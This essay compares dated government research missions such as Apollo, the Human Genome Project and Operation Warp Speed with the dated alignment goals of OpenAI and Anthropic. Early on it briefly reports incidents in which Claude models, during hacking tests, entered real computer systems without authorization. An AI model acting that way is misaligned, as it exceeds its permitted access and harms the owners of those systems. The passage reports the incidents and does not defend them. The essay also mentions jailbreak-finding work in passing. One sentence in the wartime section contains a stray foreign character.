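# What deadline-driven research missions teach about dated alignment programs

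## What a dated research goal consists of, and which ones AI laboratories have set

A dated mission is a research program with a publicly declared goal and a date by which its backers mean to reach it. Governments have run many of these programs. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the United States to land a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and later missions had target dates for igniting a fusion reaction with lasers and simulating the human brain on a computer. Since 2023, AI companies have also set dates for making their own systems safe. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each done so more than once.

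Several of these goals concern alignment, research that aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended and not cause harm of their own accord. The problem arises because engineers set up a training process that produces the billions of numbers in a modern AI model, rather than writing the model line by line. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but does not design the exact shape. Training can therefore produce habits that nobody wanted. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, got into real computer systems without authorization. A misconfigured test environment had given the models a route to the internet, which is a security failure. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and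 security efforts* (2026) also traced the incidents to alignment problems, among them a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, separates alignment from security, which protects models against theft and tampering, and from safeguards, which stop people from using models for dangerous purposes.

### The parts of a dated mission

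A full dated mission has an aim, a date, a test of success, resources, people who do the work and people who judge it. The web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" as its first pillar, with no date beside it, so this aim has no deadline to miss. Any of the six parts can stay vague even when the announcement as a whole sounds precise.

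OpenAI's Superalignment program is a useful example because the company specified more than most goal-setters do and still left gaps. *Introducing Superalignment*, published on July 5, 2023, announced a team to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. OpenAI explained that its existing methods depended on people supervising the AI, and that people would not be able to supervise something far smarter than themselves.

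OpenAI stated its aim in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it promised to "solve this problem", meaning how to steer and control such systems. Further down, it promised to solve "the core technical challenges" of superintelligence alignment. A team could solve the core challenges and still leave much of the problem unsolved. OpenAI described a research plan but did not say which challenges were the core ones.

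Its deadline was clear enough, since four years from July 2023 is July 2027. Amodei's 2025 essay was less precise. He wrote that Anthropic had a goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, interpretability being the study of what goes on inside a model. Strictly, "by 2027" means by the end of 2026, but many readers would take it to mean by the end of 2027, which adds a year to a goal announced less than three years ahead.

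It can also be unclear whether a date is a forecast or a commitment. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by the following September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information called the same date a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Eleven months later, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI described the intern as a goal and said it had met it. If the intern had been late, it would have been hard to tell from these wordings whether OpenAI had made a wrong forecast or broken a commitment.

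OpenAI gave Superalignment's test of success in a footnote, writing that solving the problem "includes providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and ...". OpenAI deserves credit for choosing a test that depended on people outside the company. But research communities do not vote on such questions, and OpenAI did not say how many researchers had to agree or name an experiment that would settle the matter. The word "includes" also left room for unstated conditions.

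OpenAI also worded its pledge of resources in two ways, even though the figure it gave, 20% of the compute it had secured to date, made this look like the firmest part of the plan. Compute is the processing power that laboratories use to train and run AI models, and it is their main scarce resource. One wording gave the 20% "to this effort", in a sentence about the new team. The other gave it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, on which OpenAI expected many teams to work, and spread it "over the next four years". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the pledge simply as 20% of "today's secured computing power". Under the second wording, OpenAI could have provided almost nothing until the last year and still kept its word. The phrase "to date" also fixed the base at its 2023 size, so if the company's compute had grown tenfold by 2027, the pledge would have equaled only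 2% of the total. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the allocation.

Other goals include no figure. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI on the policy behind Anthropic's roadmap, Williams and Freund suggested that the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals.

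OpenAI named Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment, to lead the team. The announcement contained no plan for the four-year goal if they left. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI abandoned the program, as Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) recounts.

The last element is who judges the result. An outside grader is independent of the program and decides whether the goal was met. A laboratory that appoints none grades itself. OpenAI, for example, declared its research intern finished "according to our measurements". Williams and Freund observed that Anthropic picks its own goals, assesses its own progress toward them and controls what the public versions leave out. Outsiders can check a self-graded verdict only as far as the laboratory publishes its evidence, even when the grading is honest.

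### Delivery goals and discovery goals

How much people can learn from a goal's date depends on how much of the science already exists. For a delivery goal, researchers already have most of the science and the remaining work is engineering, production or scale, whereas a discovery goal depends on findings nobody has made yet.

Planners with a delivery goal can build a schedule by listing the steps, estimating each from past experience, and adding up the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. If the total overshoots the date, they can see by how much, and can add people or cut the scope. With a discovery goal, at least one step is to find out how to do something, and planners can't estimate from past experience how long that will take. They can't work out a schedule from the known steps, so they have to set the date on some other basis.

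In alignment, the deadline has tended to come from a guess about when the result will be needed. Amodei's essay gives both a forecast for the research and a nearer goal. He would "bet strongly", he wrote, on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems by 2027, which is arguably a lower bar than the full "MRI for AI" he had in mind for the longer period. He was in a hurry because he thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he wanted to be able to see inside them before anyone deployed them. OpenAI's four-year deadline was likewise accompanied by the belief that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. OpenAI also acknowledged that controlling superintelligence would take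 "scientific and technical breakthroughs", which makes Superalignment a discovery goal by its own description.

A missed date also means something different for a delivery goal than for a discovery goal. When a delivery goal slips, the likely causes are money, management or a bad estimate, and investigators can usually find out which. When a discovery goal slips, the only reason may be that the problem was harder than anyone knew. The people running a discovery program often cannot tell halfway through whether they are on schedule.

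Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the confidence levels it attaches to its goals. *Previous goals*, its archive of closed entries from the roadmap, shows that it was "highly confident" of completing an internal report on how long to keep customers' data. It had only "moderate confidence" in building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model past its safeguards, because "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict". Anthropic finished the report three days before its target of April 1, 2026, and the jailbreak system on October 6, almost three months before its target of January 1, 2027. Unpredictable research can therefore also finish early, though this goal was not pure discovery, because Anthropic already had a technical path that it believed should succeed.

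A single goal can contain both kinds of work. Anthropic promised systematic assessments of Claude's alignment by a single date, although it expressed high confidence in the parts that did not need interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did.

### Proxy measures, goal displacement and redefinition of success

Program leaders can seldom measure an aim directly, so they pick a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the aim, such as passing a demonstration. Anthropic wanted its automated jailbreak system to keep it ahead of attackers as capable as state-sponsored teams. Its proxy was whether the system could find more substantial jailbreaks than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. By Anthropic's account, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions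 and three generations of the filters that guard against biological weapons misuse. This is strong evidence that the system outperforms bounty hunters, but weaker evidence about how it compares with state-sponsored teams, which nobody tested.

Goal displacement happens when effort shifts from a program's aim to the proxy measure or to a milestone, which is a dated intermediate result that people use to judge progress. Engineers would have displaced the goal if they had tuned the jailbreak system to those eight questions and neglected other attacks, though nothing in Anthropic's account suggests they did. The idea goes back to the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who in 1940 described officials for whom following the rules had become an end in itself. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the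 authorities try to use it for control. A year later the psychologist Donald T. Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and distort the activity it measures.

Campbell's warning also covers people who respond to pressure by changing how success is measured and leaving their work as it is. Redefinition of success is a change in the goal, its measure or its wording that makes a result count as success when it would not have counted before. Small changes of wording can do this. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to updating the public text of Claude's Constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave, within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed the wording so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. Suppose the company revises the text internally, deploys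 a model trained on it 60 days later, and publishes the revision 60 days after that. The publication would be 30 days late under the February wording but 30 days early under the July wording.

Anthropic called this a clarification and entered it in its change log, a public record of every change to a goal with its date and reason. One argument for the new trigger is that a draft affects few people if no deployed model has learned from it. The term "redefinition" describes an effect on the scoring and doesn't imply a bad motive. Whatever the reason for the change, readers need both the old and new wordings to judge whether a program succeeded.

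### The dated goals at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of OpenAI's goals are about automating AI research in general. They are included here because Superalignment planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and let it do much of the work, and OpenAI still held in 2026 that an automated AI researcher could also be an alignment researcher. OpenAI used "research intern" to mean a system that works under human direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the "researcher" due in 2028 would be able to set its own research questions.

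Anthropic published its roadmap in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023), which it has revised several times. The roadmap's goals are not binding. Anthropic publishes them partly as a "forcing function", a commitment meant to make an organization coordinate and set priorities.

| Goal | Announced | Due | Status |
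|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Superalignment | July 2023 | July 2027 (four years) | Abandoned in 2024 |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open |
| Anthropic: interpretability that detects most model problems | April 2025 | "By 2027" | Open |
| Anthropic: Frontier Safety Roadmap | February 2026 | Separate dates, April 2026 to July 2027 | Four goals completed, one retired, five open (October 19, 2026) |

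The last row covers ten goals of very different sizes, from writing an internal report to hardening the whole company against attack. Anthropic retired one of them, the goal under the alignment heading, and as of October 19 had set no new target date under that heading.

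## What a date speeds up: money, coordination and output

A forcing function like Anthropic's roadmap rests on the theory that people who have promised a result by a certain date will settle arguments and find money sooner than they otherwise would. The best evidence for this theory comes from the Apollo Moon landings, the Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed, the US program to produce COVID-19 vaccines. All three met their dates or came close. But their goals were delivery goals, or nearly so, and their budgets were very large, so it is hard to tell how much the dates contributed.

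### Apollo

When Kennedy announced his goal on May 25, 1961, the United States had about fifteen minutes of experience with human spaceflight, from Alan Shepard's suborbital flight earlier that month. But the physics of a Moon trip was centuries old, and engineers were already developing the F-1 engine that later lifted the Saturn V rocket. They lacked hardware on the right scale and answers to some practical questions, such as whether two spacecraft could meet and dock in orbit and whether the lunar surface would hold a lander's weight. NASA answered those questions while the program was under way, using two-person Gemini flights and robotic Surveyor landers, and had finished by the end of 1966.

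Engineering judgment also helped set the date. A draft of Kennedy's speech gave 1967 as the target. NASA's leaders thought a landing that year was possible but wanted a margin, and they persuaded the White House to say "before this decade is out" instead.

NASA's funding rose quickly after President Kennedy set a goal with a date in 1961. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley 2023), an economic study of the space program, puts NASA's budget at about 0.9% of federal spending in 1961 and 4.4% at its peak in 1966, a rise from roughly $7 billion to $51 billion in 2021 dollars. NASA's contractors employed 30,500 people in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965. Rivalry with the Soviet Union cannot fully explain the increase, because it had been intense since the Soviets launched the first satellite in 1957, and President Eisenhower had responded by creating NASA without committing to an all-out race. But the timing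 only suggests that the date mattered, because 1961 also brought a new president and the first human in orbit, a Soviet. NASA's share of the federal budget had fallen to 1.92% by 1970, and that year the agency canceled three planned Moon landings.

Two engineering decisions are better evidence, because the people who made them had the deadline in mind.

In 1961 most of NASA's planners favored one of two ways to reach the Moon. One was to build a gigantic rocket called Nova and send one large spacecraft to the surface and back. The other was to launch the spacecraft in pieces on smaller rockets and assemble it in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, pressed for a third plan, lunar orbit rendezvous, in which the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back up. The lander would not have to carry the heat shield or the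 fuel for the trip home, so a single Saturn V could launch the whole expedition. But the astronauts in the lander would die if they could not get back to the main ship, and nobody had yet brought two spacecraft together, even in Earth orbit.

The argument went on for about a year. In June 1962 Wernher von Braun, whose rocket center had preferred assembly in Earth orbit, backed Houbolt's plan because he thought it gave the best chance of landing within the decade. NASA announced the choice in July, although Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, kept objecting into the autumn. Each plan had merits, but the deadline gave the engineers one criterion that outranked the others. Without it, NASA could have gone on comparing the plans on cost, safety and usefulness for later missions.

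The other decision concerned testing. In September 1963 two NASA engineers told George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, that a landing within the decade was unlikely at acceptable risk. Von Braun's team was used to testing a rocket one stage at a time, flying a live first stage with dummies on top and adding a live second stage once that worked. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it takes many flights. Mueller ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first Saturn V would fly with all three stages live and a spacecraft on top. A first-stage failure would destroy everything above it and teach NASA nothing about those parts, but a successful flight would replace several separate tests. NASA had already fired the stages on the ground, which reduced the risk.

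The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. The second had serious engine trouble in April 1968, and the third carried three astronauts around the Moon that December. The landing came on July 20, 1969, five months before the deadline.

By then three astronauts had died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967. Investigators found faults in the spacecraft's design, workmanship and quality control, and people still argue about how far the rush was to blame. NASA flew no crew for 21 months after the fire and still met the deadline, which it could hardly have done if Kennedy had kept 1967 as the target date in his speech.

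### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a budget of about $3 billion and fifteen years to read the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Frederick Sanger had published the basic method in 1977, and laboratories could already buy machines that automated it, but reading three billion letters was still far too expensive. The project's first plan therefore aimed to cut the price to 50 cents a letter, so the main unknown was how fast a known process would get cheaper.

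The project's leaders divided the work into five-year plans with numerical targets. The plans started with maps of landmarks along the chromosomes, which laboratories would need to put short stretches of sequence in the right place. In 1993, with the work already ahead of the first plan, the leaders replaced it with a more ambitious one. Researchers finished one of the maps in 1994, a year early. The third plan, in 1998, called for the capacity to read 500 million letters a year at under 25 cents each. By late 2002 the laboratories could read more than 1,400 million a year at under 9 cents each. These were good milestones because a laboratory could hardly hit a target for the price and volume of accurate sequence without bringing the project closer to its aim.

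The project's most famous date came from a competitor. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, later named Celera, to sequence the genome within three years. Five months later, the public project's third plan moved the finish from 2005 to 2003 and added a 2001 deadline for a rough "working draft", which the leaders soon moved up to the spring of 2000. On June 26, 2000, Venter and Francis Collins, who led the public effort, announced their drafts together at the White House.

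The public draft covered about 90% of the genome. It had more than 150,000 gaps, and only 28% of the genome had reached the project's own standard for finished sequence. The ceremony made the job look closer to done than it was, but researchers hunting for disease genes could still use the draft, and the race got it to them years sooner than the old plan would have.

The project declared the sequence complete in April 2003, more than two years ahead of the original date and under budget. "Complete" meant that the sequence covered 99% of the gene-containing part of the genome (the target was 95%), with fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and fewer than 400 gaps. About 8% of the whole genome was still missing, much of it in long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not piece together. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, an international group, filled those gaps in 2022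 using newer machines that read much longer pieces at a time. The DNA it sequenced came from a cell line without a Y chromosome, and a complete Y followed in 2023.

The 2003 announcement was fair, since the project had published its standard beforehand and then beaten it. But that standard is a large part of why the project met its date. Nobody in 1998 knew how to read the repetitive stretches. Promising to read every letter would have turned a delivery goal into a discovery goal, and the project would have missed its deadline by about two decades.

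### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, the stated goal was to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, "with initial doses available by January 2021". Read literally, the date applies only to the first doses, and the program met it, because vaccinations began on December 14, 2020. *GAO: COVID-19 vaccine production falls short of January 2021 goal* (Craven, 2021) took the goal to be all 300 million doses by January. By that reading the program fell far short, since companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, about 21% of the total. By March 29 they had released 226 million, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), and were releasing about 24 million a week. At that rate they would have passed 300 million in the second half of April, about three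 months after the stricter deadline.

Much of the science was in place before the pandemic. The program backed six vaccines built on three kinds of platform, a method of provoking immunity that developers can adapt to a new virus. Janssen had already used its platform for an Ebola vaccine. One company had more than ten earlier animal toxicology studies on its platform and judged that it did not need new ones. But regulators had never licensed a messenger RNA vaccine, the type Pfizer and Moderna were making, and nobody knew whether any of the six would protect people against this virus. By late March 2021, three of them had emergency authorization, while Sanofi's had yet to begin its final-stage trials. Officials could accept that rate of failure because meeting the date did not depend on any single vaccine.

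Vaccine developers normally test for safety in a few volunteers, move on to larger trials, and put off most manufacturing until they know they have something to sell. Under Warp Speed, companies began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running, with the government carrying much of the financial risk. This meant doses would be available sooner if a vaccine worked, but would go to waste if it failed. Companies also overlapped the trials. Officials at one firm told GAO that they might normally spend six months reviewing mid-stage data before starting a final-stage trial, but that this time they took three weeks. Another firm skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed.

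The companies saved time mostly by cutting waiting, and they still ran the large trials. The first two authorizations were based on trials that showed about 95% efficacy and tracked side effects for a median of two months.

Government departments also cleared obstacles that no single company could. The Defense Department and the health department put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory construction, and 16 military staff filled in as quality inspectors at two plants. But Janssen's representatives warned that priority ratings for COVID-19 vaccines could reduce the supply of materials for other lifesaving medicines.

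Public money was important, at $20 billion or more by March 2021, but its form varied by contract. Moderna received payments as it reached milestones. Pfizer took no federal development money, but the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, only after regulators had authorized the vaccine. Pfizer got its authorization a week before Moderna did. A guaranteed buyer seems to have been enough for Pfizer, a large company whose partner, BioNTech, also had German government support. It's difficult to say what the January date added, because a pandemic that had killed about 449,000 Americans by early February 2021 was reason enough to hurry.

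### Separating the date from the money

To isolate the effect of a date, researchers would need to compare similar programs with similar budgets, some with deadlines and some without. Nobody has done this for national missions, but economists have studied related questions, and their results limit what we can plausibly attribute to a date.

Kantor and Whalley asked whether Apollo-era spending made American manufacturing grow. NASA may have hired firms in places that were about to grow anyway. To separate the effect of its spending from that growth, they used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology to list what a space program needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties already specialized in those technologies. NASA was in a hurry and had to buy from firms that already had the skills, so these places received its money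 for reasons unrelated to their later prospects. Kantor and Whalley then compared them with industries and counties without that head start from 1947 to 1992.

The favored places gained output, jobs and capital. Each dollar of NASA contractor spending was associated with about $1.60 of additional manufacturing output, net of the cost of materials, which is roughly what economists find for ordinary government spending. Kantor and Whalley found no sign that the new technology made neighboring manufacturers more productive, though they caution that they could not count benefits outside manufacturing, abroad, or from NASA's spending at universities and its own research centers. In their 2023 abstract, they described "meaningful economic effects", but in the published version, Kantor and Whalley (2025) called the effects "only modest". In a statement from Florida State University (2026), Kantor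 described the geopolitical benefits as real and the economic ones as more targeted than people often assume.

This is evidence against the common argument that a crash program will pay for itself through discoveries that spread across the economy, but not against the deadline as a way of getting to the Moon, which was the goal. Because all of NASA's contractors were working toward the same date, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the deadline and the money.

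Wartime research comes closer to separating them, since it had the money and the urgency but no calendar date. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) organized American civilian science during the Second World War, and its annual budget rose from $6.2 million to $142.5 million in two years. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes methods similar to Warp Speed's. OSRD paid for several approaches to the same problem at once, and in its penicillin and atomic programs it supported production before anyone had proved which approach would work. So fear of losing a war can也 lead to parallel work and early manufacturing without a public deadline. The case for a date is strongest where there is no such emergency and leaders have to create the urgency themselves, but the wartime record offers little evidence about that situation.

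Under wartime urgency, OSRD's malaria program got an existing drug into use quickly but did not deliver a new one in time. It screened more than 14,000 compounds in animals. One of them, chloroquine, became a revolutionary treatment but arrived too late for the war. Atabrine protected the troops instead. German chemists had developed it before the war, and American soldiers disliked its side effects. Researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur insisted that his men take it, and malaria cases had dropped sharply by 1944.

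In the longer run, OSRD seems to have done more for the economy than Apollo did. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, found that OSRD contracts set off clusters of high-technology business and employment around the country that lasted until at least the 1970s. Their study measured different outcomes from Kantor and Whalley's, and OSRD worked on dozens of problems while Apollo worked on one, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that hurried research has no single typical payoff.

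The best comparison group in this literature comes from a study of individual scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding biology in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically gave grants of three to five years for projects with defined deliverables, and cut off researchers who fell short. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appointed scientists for about five years, usually renewed them at least once, let them change direction, and gave two years of tapering support to those it dropped. HHMI's first review was also lenient, in that a scientist's achievements made no significant difference to the odds of a first renewal, though they did affect the odds of a second.

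The three economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group. By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also moved into newer topics and produced 35% more flops, which the economists defined as papers that ranked below anything the scientist had previously published. One would expect these results from people taking bigger risks.

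For a discovery goal, the timing of the effect matters as much as its size. The two groups performed about equally for three years, so a funder who checked then would have seen no benefit from patience. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only four to five years after their appointment, and OpenAI gave Superalignment four years.

There is reason to be careful with these numbers because HHMI chose its scientists, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something bold. HHMI labs also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded ones. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would work beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear how far the model could scale. The study tested long terms, freedom, feedback and tolerance of failure together, so it cannot show that the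 longer term alone caused the effect. A grant cycle also differs from a public mission, since a laboratory could announce a ten-year goal and leave its researchers alone until year six.

Some people manage bold work on a short deadline anyway. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a project on targeting genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it, knowing he would lose his funding if he didn't have strong data in time. He got the data within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. But he succeeded by ignoring the plan his funders had approved, which most scientists with a lab to support would hesitate to do.

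### The missions that people forget

Apollo is famous because it worked, which makes it a poor guide to whether dated missions work in general. Suppose governments launch a hundred missions with deadlines, the deadlines make no difference, and twenty missions succeed. If people retell only those twenty, deadlines will seem to work. Avoiding this mistake requires studying the other eighty too, but historians write less about failed programs, which sometimes change their names or goals.

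The Soviet lunar program is the closest comparison to Apollo. In August 1964 the Soviet leadership secretly ordered a landing by 1967 or 1968. Soviet engineers took a shortcut similar to Mueller's, flying their N1 rocket with all its stages live, but unlike NASA they had not fired the complete first stage on the ground. All four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and no cosmonaut reached the Moon. The Soviet program also had less money and feuding design bureaus, so one can't attribute the failure to the deadline. It does show that a deadline and a willingness to skip steps are not enough to succeed.

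Most lists of role models leave out the national effort against cancer that President Nixon called for in 1971, when he invoked the Moon landing. Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024) point out in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* that the effort fell far short of its aspirations. Most lists also leave out the National Ignition Facility, a laser-fusion laboratory that missed its 2012 target, and the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a self-driving military vehicle of the 1980s.

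A subtler bias comes from how leaders choose dates. The Human Genome Project moved its target finish date up to 2003 when costs were falling and a competitor had entered the race. The work might have sped up anyway, and the new date may partly have been a prediction that it would. Leaders who announce a deadline when success already looks likely will tend to meet it, and observers may then credit the deadline instead of the conditions that made success likely.

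These problems come up repeatedly in a dispute about whether governments should organize more of their research as missions. The best-known advocate is the economist Mariana Mazzucato, whose book *Mission Economy* (2021) presents Apollo as a model of a government that sets a bold direction, takes risks and gets different industries to work together. According to Esbri, a Swedish institute for research on entrepreneurship, she argues that traditional capitalism won't solve society's largest problems by itself, and that government and industry should share the risks and rewards. She also wants missions to be measurable and time-bound, and to leave room for many competing bottom-up solutions.

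Henrekson and colleagues argue that modern economies depend on many people trying different things and dropping what fails. They think large missions tend to favor powerful interest groups, and that governments would do better to set fair general rules. Their book is openly a critique, and most of its contributors share their position.

The book's most useful evidence is a review by Maral Batbaatar and three coauthors, who searched for every study that described a mission with some kind of data and found 28 papers covering 49 missions. Going by the papers' own descriptions, they classed 33% of the missions as successes, 8% as failures and 59% as still under way. Of the roughly 20 finished missions, about 16 succeeded. On its face that is an excellent record, which is surprising in a book that argues against missions.

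The figure probably reflects mainly which missions get papers written about them. The reviewers began partly from Mazzucato's publications and followed the citations, and many of the older successes were wartime projects. The OECD, an organization of mainly wealthy countries, requires a mission to have measurable, ambitious and time-bound targets. Most of the 49 did not meet that definition, so the sample is weak evidence about deadlines in particular. Missions with technological or agricultural aims succeeded more often than those with broad social or ecological aims. This fits the record of Apollo and the genome project, but with only 20 finished cases the difference could easily be chance.

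Batbaatar and her coauthors found no mission whose evaluators had done a cost-benefit analysis or considered what the same money and people might have achieved elsewhere. The critics count this against missions, and it is fair to ask for such an analysis before spending billions. But without those comparisons, neither Mazzucato nor her critics can show whether missions beat the alternatives.

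## How a date selects the research direction

A deadline affects which ideas a program pursues as well as how fast it pursues them. Suppose planners promise a working machine in ten years. They expect to spend four years developing its parts and three years assembling it, so they have to choose a design by the end of year three. They can choose only among the designs they know about by then, and they have reason to prefer the one with the fewest open questions, since any open question could make them late. They have to rule out an approach that would work better but needs eight more years.

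After that, changing course gets more expensive every year. Managers hire people who know the chosen approach, sign contracts for it and build equipment around it. If a rival laboratory finds something better in year five, the program would have to write off much of this investment and begin a seven-year job with five years left. Its leaders may well stay with the original approach, even though anyone starting fresh would pick the newer one.

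Some of this happens without a deadline, because scientists get attached to their ideas and institutions are reluctant to abandon what they have built. A Japanese computer project of the 1980s and an American car program of the 1990s give some idea of how much a deadline adds.

### The Fifth Generation Computer project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Most computers then executed instructions one at a time. The planners wanted many processors to work in parallel to draw conclusions from a store of knowledge.

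A committee held well over 100 meetings between 1979 and 1981 to choose this aim, according to Koichi Furukawa, a researcher on the project whose account appears in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993). The committee settled on a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. The schedule allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the full prototype. MITI later added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the total cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

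The committee also chose the style of programming before the research began. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for answers. Given a list of parents and their children, and a rule that a grandparent is a parent's parent, the computer can find all the grandparents. The best-known logic language, Prolog, came from Europe. American AI researchers mostly used another language, LISP, as the economist Thayer Watkins recounts in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

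Prolog soon proved hard to run on many processors at once, because it answers a question by trying one rule after another and backing up at dead ends. Researchers at ICOT, the institute that ran the project, therefore designed a new language, KL1, in which a program commits to the first rule whose conditions hold and never backs up. This made parallel work easier, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, argues that this loss probably reduced the project's impact. Furukawa, however, considered the design behind KL1 the most important achievement for the project's success, because it let one group build hardware for the language while another wrote software in it. The two judgments are compatible. Dividing the work helped ICOT deliver on time, but it also meant that another change of language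 would have disrupted both groups.

In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the computer scientist David Warren thought that the project's fixed length, phases, milestones and promised hardware suited industrial development better than ten years of basic research, and seemed to have prevented necessary changes of direction. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes a more flexible plan, in which planners wrote the details of each stage only at the end of the previous one. The switch from Prolog shows that the plan could change, but ICOT kept its framework of logic programming on purpose-built parallel machines to the end.

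ICOT delivered the machines. It reported that one had 512 processors and another had 256, and that a theorem-proving program ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors. Feigenbaum and colleagues reported a measured speed of 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range but near the bottom. Warren wrote that when the project began, the best Prolog systems managed 40,000 inferences a second and large parallel machines hardly existed.

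Ordinary computers were improving outside ICOT too, and *Report on ICOT* (Stickel, 1992) explained why this was a problem for anyone building special processors. A chip designed for one programming language can beat a general-purpose chip at running that language. But its makers must spread the development costs over few customers, while companies with a mass market can keep paying for improvements until their chips catch up, even at tasks that don't suit them. Warren judged that general-purpose chips had already equaled or passed the single-processor machines ICOT had built earlier in the project.

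ICOT's figures suggest that the parallel machines also lost their advantage quickly. If the smaller of the two machines produced the 150 million inferences a second, each of its 256 processors contributed about 0.6 million. In November 1993, less than two years after showing its finished prototype, ICOT released a version of KL1 for ordinary workstations. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) gives its speed on a DEC machine as 3.7 million inferences a second, about six times the estimate for one ICOT processor. The comparison is rough because the two speeds may come from different tests.

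The special hardware also limited who could use the software. ICOT had written its major programs in KL1, and they ran only on its own parallel machines. MITI gave its results away in 1992, but then had to pay 1.3 billion yen a year for a two-year follow-on project, mainly to make the software run on other computers.

Someone checking progress against the milestones would have predicted little of this. A specialist in advanced computing at Argonne National Laboratory told the Los Angeles Times in October 1989 that the researchers were "pretty much on track". They were on track to build the machine they had promised, but the milestones didn't measure whether people would still want it in 1992.

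Evaluators disagreed about the final result, partly because they disagreed about its purpose. A New York Times story from June 1992, which Watkins reproduces, described a path that seemed wise in 1982 but was at odds with the computer industry ten years later. Feigenbaum and colleagues wrote that ICOT had demonstrated its applications but put none into use, and that Japan's computer makers had become disenchanted. A committee appointed by MITI thought highly of the results as academic work but judged that companies could not sell them within a few years. But Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argued that commercial success had never been the goal, and that MITI had mainly wanted to fund basic research that would also benefit other countries.

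By that standard the project did much better. Warren called it "a considerable success" and credited it with stimulating research around the world, including new institutes in Europe and the United States. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* adds that it trained a generation of Japanese researchers in fields the country had neglected. *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri and colleagues, 1997) found that the project had spread knowledge well but doubted that it should be a model for later projects.

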